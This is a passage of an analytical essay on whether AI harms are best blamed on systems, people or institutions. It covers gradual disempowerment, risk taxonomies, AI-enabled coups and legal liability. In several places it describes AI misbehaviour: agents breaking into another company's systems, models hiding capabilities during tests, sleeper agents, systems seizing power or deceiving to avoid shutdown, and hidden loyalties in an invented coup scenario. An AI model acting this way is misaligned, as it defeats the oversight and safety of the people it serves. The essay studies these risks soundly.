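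This doesn't show that a company has a mind. Harari could answer that some people chose the procedure and other people followed it. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. Whichever account is right, anyone who wants to predict the release has to know the company's procedure as well as the directors' opinions.

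### Where companies and AI systems differ

List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on "social" hardware instead of electronics. Both companies and AI systems combine information from many sources and can do things that no individual decided on. In both, people can share responsibility by carrying out an action, authorising it or designing the system behind it. List argues that these shares may not add up to the responsibility a single person would have had for the same harm. He would therefore hold the company or AI system itself responsible if it could make moral judgements and had enough information and control. He thinks that some companies already meet this standard, partly through their ethics committees and compliance departments, but that early AI systems fall far short of it.

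List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system met this standard or its legal representatives took full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his paper, argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

List recognises that people make up a company, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. A company's actions consist of what its members do under its rules, which is why he needed the voting results to show that its views aren't simply theirs. An AI system's outputs don't consist of its developers' actions, and the system can keep running when they aren't there. List concludes that an AI system could become even more independent of people than a company can.

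This difference also matters for safety. An executive who plans a fraud usually needs accountants to falsify the books, and any of them may refuse or call a journalist. List accepts that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do, but he thinks it doesn't matter how the company acquires this ability. It matters if the members leave, because a company that replaces its accountants with AI systems loses people who might have objected, unless someone has built the systems to object too.

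### Whether "AI agent" hides the company

Western University's *We the Doomers* traces a split among people who worry about AI to whether they focus on the agency of machines or of social institutions.

In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin argues that institutions are the actors. He says AI systems get their purposes from outside and have no internal representation of their situation. When a system doesn't serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator changes it. Like Margaryan, he thinks calling such a system an agent diverts attention from those responsible, whom he identifies as the companies and authorities that build or buy it for their own ends. His example is the claim that AI takes people's jobs. In his view, executives decide to cut jobs, and describing automation as a force of nature helps companies that profit from workers' fear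 by paying low wages.

His point about jobs is convincing, because a layoff is a management decision no matter how capable the software is. His claim about internal representations is weaker, because Arghal and colleagues partly decoded a map from a model's activity. Surveys or experiments could test the separate question of whether the word "agent" makes audiences blame companies less.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), made a broader case. They called AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and rejected the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. They expected its large social harms, such as inequality and mass surveillance, to come from people and organisations using it to advance their own interests. Their main reason for optimism about control was that organisations test a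 technology on small jobs before they trust it with big ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owner would shut it down long before giving it a factory to run. (They left military AI out of their analysis.)

One objection is that an institution can be responsible for a system it can't predict or steer. A firm that stores explosives may have to pay for the damage from an explosion even if nobody knows what set it off. Likewise, an AI company may rightly be held responsible for a system's behaviour even if it doesn't know how to prevent it. So Rehak could be right about whom to hold responsible even if people who worry about misalignment are right about what will happen. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism and argues that better governance and technical progress on alignment are urgent.

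Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved some way towards this objection. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, but that controlling increasingly capable agents is not a solved problem. They thought known methods would have prevented this incident, but admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This admission weakens their 2025 forecast but supports their choice of actor, because a company left the precautions out.

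They still defend the general approach. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform.

### How institutions could stop needing people

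Institutions can provide stability only if something keeps them working for people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove much of what now keeps them doing so.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people may matter even more. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate them and listen to their demands. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70%, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

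AI could offer cheaper and faster replacements for people in almost all of these roles. Gwern described the pressure firms face to drop human approval, and a state that keeps human analysts may likewise fall behind a rival. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect machines to take over, so they become less competitive sooner. Early prosperity would be weak evidence that it will last, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

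Companies and states that need people less also have less reason to please them. Suppose a government taxes all income at 25%, and wages make up 60% of income. Workers then provide 60% of its revenue. If AI triples the size of the economy while wages fall to 10% of income, revenue also triples, but workers provide only a tenth of it. The government then has much less to lose by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing citizens much or giving them a say.

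One institution could try to correct another. For example, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could leave people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Culture might not correct the problem either. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers.

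People could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and none seized power. In the milder outcome, they stay comfortable but have little say in how the economy or the state develops. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The comparison with oil states is only partly convincing. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state gets a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments compete for their support because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and that pensioners benefit from living in a state that needs other people. No country has yet reached the point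 where the state needs hardly anyone, so the effect is untested.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. In their account, each change reinforces the next and meets little resistance. Jedlička points out that people have often resisted disruptive machines. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He expects AI to divide people into two hostile camps, those whose living depends on it and those it has displaced. The expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval before the technology arrives.

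He also doubts the process would be global. The European Union's job protection and social security might soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party could restrict how companies use AI. Countries could therefore take different paths, and some might reverse course.

This is a good argument that the slide wouldn't be smooth, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Jedlička says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, though Jedlička thinks too briefly, and they expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it spreads. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios still needed them, but workers can't put pressure on anyone by striking once nobody needs them. So the historical examples give more reason to expect resistance to succeed early in the process than late.

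Others doubt that institutions will ever stop needing people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even AI with general human-level ability would not make a "truly post-human bureaucracy" possible. If they are right, governments will continue to depend on officials who can object, and the process could stop partway. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that nothing about AI itself requires developers to focus on replacing workers. They blame economic incentives and the culture of computer science, and they want more research on tools that help people work. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about economic incentives too, and such tools will help only if companies have a reason to choose them over replacing workers.

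### What an institutional account predicts

People who attribute AI failures to the system alone would expect a model to fail in much the same way wherever it runs. Those who take an institutional view would expect its failures to depend also on the organisation around it, including that organisation's competitors, incentives and staff.

Competition should make safety worse where others pay for the harm a company causes. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, found this pattern in the early American steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, among others. Customers couldn't easily judge how safe a company was, so careful companies spent more and gained little from it. Companies stopped racing to cut corners when regulation made them pay for poor safety. An institutional account therefore predicts that a new law can make AI safer before any model improves.

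Self-driving cars fit this prediction fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Waymo with a strong safety culture and the best safety record of four companies. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped Waymo succeed, but four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company that could be patient.

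Social media turned out differently. TikTok's success pressured its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the contrast mostly by how easily people can trace a harm to a product. A car crash immediately damages the manufacturer's reputation, whereas researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to their users. So AI products whose harms are hard to trace should stay dangerous for longer than others, even if the models inside them are equally good.

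Staffing matters even without AI. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and sank, killing almost 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge. The company had put fewer officers on this route than on its shorter crossing to Calais, and managers had dismissed captains' requests for a light showing whether the doors were closed. List recounts that the inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Replacing the sleeping crewman would have fixed none of the other weaknesses.

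The same reasoning suggests a way to tell how much of a problem comes from the organisation and how much from the model. Suppose 1,000 similar shops use the same e-mail assistant. Half pay a clerk to read every reply before it goes out and have five leaks in a year, while the other half have cut the job and have 50. The model can't explain the difference, because every shop uses the same one. If the developer then replaces the model and leaks fall by half in both groups, the model was also part of the problem. But the shops without a clerk would still have ten times as many leaks as the others, and competition would still give them a reason not to hire one.

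## How the choice of actor changes which risks come first

People who list the risks of AI usually sort them by who or what does the harm. This sorting affects which risks get attention and money before anyone has estimated how likely or serious they are.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 many analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. An analyst who sees misuse looks at the person who abused the technology and tries to change that person's motives or access. An analyst who sees an accident looks at the system that behaved unexpectedly and wants its engineers to be more careful or competent. Both expect that changing one party's behaviour would make the harm much less likely.

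Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure as a third perspective, for cases where changing one party would make little difference. Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War, though others dispute this. Timetables interlocked, so a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which put pressure even on governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves. Nobody had misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. AI might have a similar effect if it helped one nuclear power find another's hidden missiles. The country that owned the missiles might then strike first in a crisis for fear of losing them, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

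What looks like an accident can also have structural causes. When a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

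Negligence fits these categories badly. In the discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, one contributor placed it between accident and misuse, because a negligent company doesn't intend the harm but isn't just unlucky either. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas calling something "structural" suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong. That is a good reason to use the word carefully in cases like Uber's, where the pressure on engineers was structural but particular people still switched off the brake.

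### A decision tree with no AI actor

Safety engineers use fault trees, which branch until every possible failure has a place. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built one for harms to whole societies. They asked whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were united and whether they acted deliberately. This gave six types:

1. Nobody in particular is responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the American stock market by over $1 trillion in minutes.
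2. One group made the technology, and its effects were much bigger than the group expected.
3. The group expected big effects, but they were worse than it expected.
4. The group didn't care about the harm.
5. Criminals used the technology as a weapon.
6. A state used it as a weapon.

Critch and Russell's classification is useful because its types of risk call for different remedies. They acknowledge that a classification can cover every risk and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. For example, they imagine a chatbot that often tells people to "get some distance" from stress. The advice is harmless for one person, but if half of all young adults get it along with their friends, many may leave their jobs and colleges. Critch and Russell therefore want AI systems to act more cautiously when more copies are running. For companies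 that don't care about the harm they cause, they recommend outside audits and AI systems that auditors can understand.

In all six types, the actors are people or institutions. A system that turned against its makers would fall under the second or third type, as an effect that was bigger or worse than they expected. Critch and Russell take such behaviour seriously. In one of their stories, an assistant that drafts e-mails gets better feedback when it makes users nervous, so it learns to warn them that their friends might take offence. Over the years, people come to distrust one another. But the classification depends on what the company expected, not on what the assistant was pursuing. This keeps attention on the company, but it also puts an annoying e-mail feature in the same group as a system that deceives people to avoid being switched off.

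### What writers list and what people report

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from other people's lists. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It classifies 1,480 of these risks by which entity causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurs before or after a system's release.

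| Question | Share of the risks |
|---|---|
| Which entity? | AI 42%, human 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear about 30% |
| When? | After release 62%, before release 13%, both or unclear 25% |

These figures show how often writers list a kind of risk, not how often it happens or how much damage it does. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that dividing causes into human and AI is a simplification. They still suggest that regulators could use training requirements for human-caused risks and technical standards for AI-caused ones. That approach could misdirect regulators in a case like the furniture shop's. A classifier could easily attribute the leak to the AI because the assistant sent the file, and a regulator would then write standards for models, even though the shop could have prevented the leak by changing one permission.

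Reports of actual incidents look quite different. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same scheme to about 1,600 of them. It classifies 51% as intentional and attributes 57% of 2025 incidents to malicious actors. Most of the malicious cases involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The Initiative also reports that the share attributed to people rather than AI has risen every year since 2021.

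This is good evidence that fraudsters cause a lot of today's reported harm, but weak evidence about AI systems escaping human control, because such escapes might be rare until one is disastrous. Reporting is also voluntary, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges, and a fake video of a politician is much easier to notice than an assistant that quietly sends out the wrong files.

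Two experts can read the same incident reports and disagree about the cause. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified ten incidents separately, then agreed on joint answers. On the questions about cause, all eight language models tested matched the joint answers more often than the experts had matched each other. Ten incidents are too few to rank the models.

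*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) adds organisations as a third kind of actor. It analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents, recorded the responsible party as well as the cause, and traced many incidents to poor practice inside organisations. A scheme with only "human" and "AI" as categories would hide this, because it would put a thief and a badly run company in the same category.

### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

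Governments get much of their vocabulary for AI risk from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks into malicious use (26 pages), malfunctions (13) and systemic risks (12). The page split partly reflects the evidence, since criminals already use AI and nobody has yet lost control of it on a large scale. It also reflects a choice to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, whereas the previous edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

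The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) introduced malfunctions as risks that exist even when users have "no intention to cause harm". It therefore looks first at the user, and at the system only when the user means no harm. "Malfunction" is also an odd word for loss of control, which the 2026 edition puts beside ordinary unreliability, because a system that skilfully pursues something nobody wanted isn't broken the way a faulty brake is.

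None of the eight kinds of risk in the 2026 contents list has a company or a government in its title. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly treat companies as part of the background. They divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks to find where people can intervene, and treat competition and corporate indifference as "amplifiers" that make all three worse. Critch and Russell made indifference a type of its own, so their classification treats a careless company as the source of a risk rather than as a circumstance that worsens other risks. Grey and Segerie do warn that most real risks will combine several causes.

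### Twenty incidents and two counting rules

The counting rule can change which risks come first. Suppose an agency investigates twenty incidents and agrees on all the facts. In eight, a person set out to do harm with an AI system. In seven, the system took a harmful step that nobody had requested. In the remaining five, many individually reasonable steps combined to cause harm.

One investigator looks for the human decision closest to the harm, while another looks for the first party that went against what someone had asked of it. In the eight deliberate cases, that party is the person, who broke the developer's rules for using the system.

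| Rule | Person | AI system | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest human decision | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| First departure from what was asked | 8 | 7 | 5 |

If the agency divided £20 million in proportion, the first investigator would spend all of it on users and operators. The second would spend £8 million on them and £7 million on the behaviour of AI systems, leaving £5 million with no obvious use.

The first investigator was bound to get twenty out of twenty, because somebody always decided to switch the system on, so we learn nothing about AI from that result. The second rule can give different results, but they depend on how clearly people stated their requests. If three of the seven requests were vague enough to allow the harmful step, those cases contain no departure, and the count changes to eight, four and eight.

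Aviation investigators can record several causes for one crash without having to say which was the real one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes their scheme, which allows for a cause at each of four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it more likely, the supervision and the organisation. For the Uber crash, an investigator could record that the brake was off, the decision to switch it off and the pressure on the unit. The total number of causes would then exceed the number of incidents, which would be harder to sum up in a headline but would give a more useful list of things to fix.

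### What each choice of actor brings forward

| Actor | Leading risk | Warning signs | Favoured remedy | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Misuse, such as fraud, hacking or weapons | Suspicious requests; tests in which a model helps novices do something dangerous | Screening users and refusing harmful requests | Harm that nobody intended |
| Person with AI | Mistakes that the person should catch but doesn't | Approvals that take seconds; hardly any corrections | Testing the two together and allowing time for checks | The employer who sets the workload |
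| Company or state | Carelessness, competition and abuse of power | Cuts to safety staff; safeguards that managers switch off | Liability, regulation and outside audits | A dangerous model in a careful organisation |
| AI system | Misalignment and loss of control | Steps nobody requested; different behaviour during tests | Better training and monitoring of the model | Whoever gives an obedient system its orders |

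Different risks show their warning signs in different places, so an organisation that watches for one risk may never see the others. Misuse shows up in users' requests, and institutional trouble in budgets and staffing. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal whether a clerk still checks the assistant's replies, but a shopkeeper could find out by planting a few mistakes in them and counting how many the clerk catches.

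Signs of misalignment are getting harder to interpret. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) describes behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing. A model that can tell it is being tested may hide what it can do or behave better than usual. Developers also use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so people may struggle to verify that oversight.

Focusing on the person has a different weakness. A company can close a fraudster's account only if it runs the model. According to the Singapore Consensus, models that anyone can download, whose safeguards criminals can remove, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend keeping dangerous material out of the training data, since that safeguard is currently the hardest to remove. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop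 someone making a pathogen no matter which model had helped.

### Why obedience removes one danger and enlarges another

If developers built an AI system that always did what its owner wanted, the seven incidents in which a system took a harmful step on its own would mostly disappear. The eight deliberate incidents could get worse, because the system would never refuse an order and would carry it out competently.

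Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this question for AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work. If such a system had goals its developers didn't want, it would have a reason to seize power, because power would help it achieve almost any goal. If it were aligned, the people in charge could use it to seize power themselves. They could not do this with a badly misaligned system, because it would not reliably follow their plan.

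The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin criticises the first half of this argument. He argues that a moderate amount of power may serve a goal as well as an extreme amount, and that trying to seize more has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this is less true of goals with no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, and that a vastly superior system might be able to take over easily. They consider their argument credible but not established, and say that settling it would require extensive empirical evidence.

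Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, explain how the misuse might happen. Kulveit and colleagues feared that institutions would gradually stop needing people, without anyone planning it. Davidson and colleagues consider someone who deliberately replaces the people who could refuse an order, and identify three developments that would help:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader alone.
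- Insiders could secretly train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve the public. If it then helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign.

In one fictional example, the American government puts all advanced AI development under one director. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders these systems to build a hidden loyalty into everything they make. The army later buys drones and tanks with this loyalty built in. When the president tries to escalate a war, the director has robots surround the White House.

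This scenario depends on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, and on armed forces that give them a lot of responsibility. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious, but think competition could rush them. Parts of the scenario already have precedents. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Coups have also succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

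Someone who looks only for misalignment could miss the plot entirely, since every system does exactly what the director wants. In the discussion of the post, several people proposed training AI systems to refuse such orders, even from their owners. Others objected that if developers gave a powerful system the wrong values, nobody might be able to change them afterwards. Both sides have a point, because a system that can refuse a coup leader can also refuse a legitimate correction, and the earlier idea of making AI systems resist strangers but obey their owners doesn't help when the owner is the threat. Davidson and colleagues place some hope in safeguards that no leader could remove alone, such as government oversight and terms of service that the software itself enforces.

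### The costs of each error

Treating an agent as a tool can be a more expensive mistake than the reverse. Suppose that limiting and monitoring the furniture shop's assistant costs £500 a year, and prevents £25,000 of damage if the assistant is the kind of system that takes harmful steps on its own. These precautions are worth the money if the chance that it is such a system is above 500 / 25,000, or 2%. The shopkeeper can therefore think the assistant is almost certainly a tool and still have good reason to take them.

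With more powerful systems, the gap between the two losses could be much greater. Grey and Segerie point out that people can't learn from a catastrophe they never recover from, which makes it risky to wait for proof that a system has aims of its own. But multiplying an enormous loss by a tiny probability can justify almost any precaution, including very harmful ones. Anyone who argues this way has to defend the probability they use, and tests of agency can't yet supply it.

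Treating a tool as an agent also has drawbacks that this calculation doesn't include. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists anthropomorphising among the ways people come to depend on AI systems or trust them when they shouldn't. A company may also call its system an independent agent to avoid blame, as Margaryan feared. Safety researchers could waste time looking for hidden motives in a program whose owner simply gave it bad instructions.

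Thinking of an AI assistant as a simple tool and thinking of it as a trusted colleague are errors that can lead to the same accident. One shopkeeper may give the assistant access to every customer record because she assumes a tool won't do anything unexpected. Another may do the same because she trusts it as she would a colleague. Safety depends on whether people respond to the word "agent" by watching the system more closely or by trusting it more.

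### Whether the remedies compete

Money and expert attention are limited, so the remedies must compete to some extent, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Slattery and colleagues say the field still needs to estimate how likely and severe the risks are, and work out which remedies would be best for the most important ones.

Some remedies conflict in ways that more money wouldn't fix. Keeping a dangerous model from the public makes it harder for criminals to use, but leaves a few executives or officials in control of it, an outcome that Davidson and colleagues fear. Publishing the model would spread that power but make criminal use harder to prevent. A government could give access to outside auditors and several rival institutions but not the public, though someone could then steal the model from more places.

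Trying to prevent one danger may make another worse. One commenter on the post by Davidson and colleagues suggested that leaders who worry about a coup might put their own allies in charge of AI companies and speed up the race with China. Another argued that preventing coups could be a mistake. If a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it, a 20% chance of an AI takeover means an expected loss of 20%. A human takeover that prevented the AI takeover would reduce that loss to 10%.

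This argument has a weak point, described in a reply in the same discussion. A coup leader would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and could not use many people to supervise them, because most people would oppose the coup. Misaligned systems would have an excellent opportunity to take power themselves. If the systems still handed power to the leader, they were probably well aligned, and an AI takeover was never very likely. The coup would then mostly have replaced futures in which nobody seized power. The reply seems right, though it is only an argument about events that haven't happened.

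There is better reason to think that many remedies can work together. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking models for hidden loyalties, disclosing what they can do, monitoring their activity and protecting them from tampering, all of which would also help against a misaligned system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly favour good governance, ways of controlling AI systems that don't rely on their goodwill, and training that makes them harder to manipulate.

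Technical and institutional remedies often depend on each other. The Singapore Consensus finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use them. The Uber car had an emergency brake, but the company had switched it off, so better engineering alone would not have helped. Stricter rules would also have achieved little if no working brake had existed.

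Other remedies work without anyone knowing who the attacker is. The Singapore Consensus now treats society's ability to withstand failures and attacks as a separate research area. New models have raised the number of vulnerabilities people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Fixing those vulnerabilities quickly would protect a hospital from a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent that had escaped its test environment.

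The twenty invented incidents show why such remedies deserve more attention than they get. Screening users could have prevented at most eight of them, and better-behaved models at most seven. Suppose tighter permissions would have stopped three of the deliberate incidents, four where the AI system took an unrequested step, and two of the rest. Tighter permissions would then have prevented nine incidents, more than either of the other remedies could, yet someone who started by choosing an actor might not have put them first.

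## Who is held responsible

Tighter permissions can prevent a leak before anyone has settled who would be at fault. But once the furniture shop's assistant has sent out a customer's bank details, somebody has to decide who pays and who deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible when a machine has learned its behaviour, which he called a responsibility gap.

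### The argument for a gap

Applied to the shop, the argument has five steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The developer trained the assistant but did not write the rule that produced this reply, and could not have predicted it.
3. The shop and the clerk could not have predicted it either, and nobody was watching when the message went out.
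4. The assistant itself is not something that people can properly blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the leak.

Matthias thought society would have to choose between giving up such machines and accepting the responsibility gap. Krook (2026) adds in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent can depart from a request because it is misaligned, makes a simple error, or follows an instruction that an outsider has slipped into its input. Harm is even harder to trace to one person when many agents and companies contribute to it. Keshet and List would both accept the fourth step for today's systems.

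It is unclear how specifically people must foresee a harm to be at fault for it. Anyone who connects a language model to customers' bank details can predict that it will sometimes send those details to the wrong person, even if nobody could have predicted this reply to this stranger. A factory owner can likewise expect accidents without knowing which worker will get hurt. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, the shop was already at fault when it gave the assistant access to the files.

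### Negligence, strict liability and answering in advance

Negligence law works roughly this way. It asks whether someone took reasonable care, and a formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947 is a common way to explain what that means. A person is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss.

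Suppose the assistant has a 10% chance each year of causing a leak that would cost customers £50,000. Paying the clerk to approve attachments costs £2,000 a year and reduces the chance to 2%. This prevents an average of £4,000 of damage a year, so a shop that doesn't do it is negligent. Removing the last 2% would cost another £3,000 and prevent only £1,000 of damage, so a careful shop can accept that risk.

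A Canadian tribunal applied the idea of reasonable care to a chatbot in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's rules didn't allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, without having to decide whether anyone could have predicted that particular answer, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

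A negligence rule still leaves some victims without compensation. If the careful shop's 2% risk comes true, its customers bear the £50,000 loss. Under strict liability, the shop would pay even though it had done nothing wrong. The usual argument is that the shop profits from the assistant and can insure against the loss, while the customers never chose the risk.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested another solution in 2015, this one for military robots. Before an army used one, a person of high standing would accept responsibility for whatever it did, as a condition of holding a prestigious post. Someone would then always be responsible, even if that person had no other connection to the harm.

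Signing an agreement doesn't make anyone guilty. The philosopher John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people often want a deserving person to punish, and compensation doesn't provide one. An officer who volunteers to take the punishment could be a scapegoat.

Strict liability and advance agreements can therefore always determine who pays, but they can't always identify someone to blame. This may not be a problem. When a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road, most people call it an accident and don't think someone must be to blame. Having no one to blame matters more if a company can bring it about on purpose, for example by keeping no records of what its AI agents do. The company would then deserve blame for keeping no records, whatever the agents did.

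### Employees, dogs and risky agents

Courts already deal with harm done by beings that have aims of their own. If a delivery driver runs someone over while working, the employer generally has to pay, even if the employer chose and trained the driver with care. The driver's own intentions don't excuse the employer. In many American states, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. So calling an AI system an agent does not automatically excuse its owner, which should reduce Margaryan's worry about the word, at least in court.

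Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed sorting AI systems by how risky they are and by whether someone can answer for them. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that they started from medieval English law, which treated safe dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves differently.

| | Has an accountable owner | Has no clear owner |
|---|---|---|
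| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: AI agents that earn money and create more agents, with no human in control |

Under a scheme that compares AI systems to animals, New York City's chatbot for businesses would count as a Pomeranian. It told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody had programmed those answers, but the city would still have to correct them and compensate anyone they harmed. Owners of riskier systems, which the scheme compares to pit bulls, would face closer regulation. A system that nobody could control would be like a wolf, which people in medieval England killed, although they tolerated foxes.

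The scheme makes ownership more important than whether the system has a mind, which helps courts because they know much more about ownership. But unlike a dog, an AI system could copy itself or hire other systems. It could also move from one category to another much faster than regulators could reclassify it. The scheme is least helpful for systems classed as wolves, because they have no owner for a victim to sue.

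Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, made a more general proposal in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin assume that AI systems have no intentions, so these rules would treat an AI system more leniently than a person who did the same thing. A company could then reduce its liability by replacing an employee with software.

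One proposal is to judge harm caused by AI systems by objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done and ignore what was in anyone's mind. Under it, the people and companies that design and use a system are its principals, the legal term for those on whose behalf an agent acts, and they have to take reasonable care to reduce the risks it creates. If a chatbot invented a crime and attributed it to a real person, a court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent such false statements, not whether the chatbot meant to lie.

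This avoids the dispute about whether the standard philosophical account of action applies to machines. If Ayres and Balkin are wrong and AI systems do have intentions, the principals can still be liable, as employers are for their employees. It is harder to decide what to compare the system with. An AI assistant might leak fewer files than the average clerk but occasionally leak one that no clerk would have sent. A court would approve of the assistant if it considered the total number of leaks, but not if it considered only that mistake.

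A company that sells AI can also be an agent in the legal sense. In 2024 an American judge let a job applicant proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software employers use to screen candidates. The theory was that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to the company, whether or not the software itself was an agent.

### Ferguson's hammer

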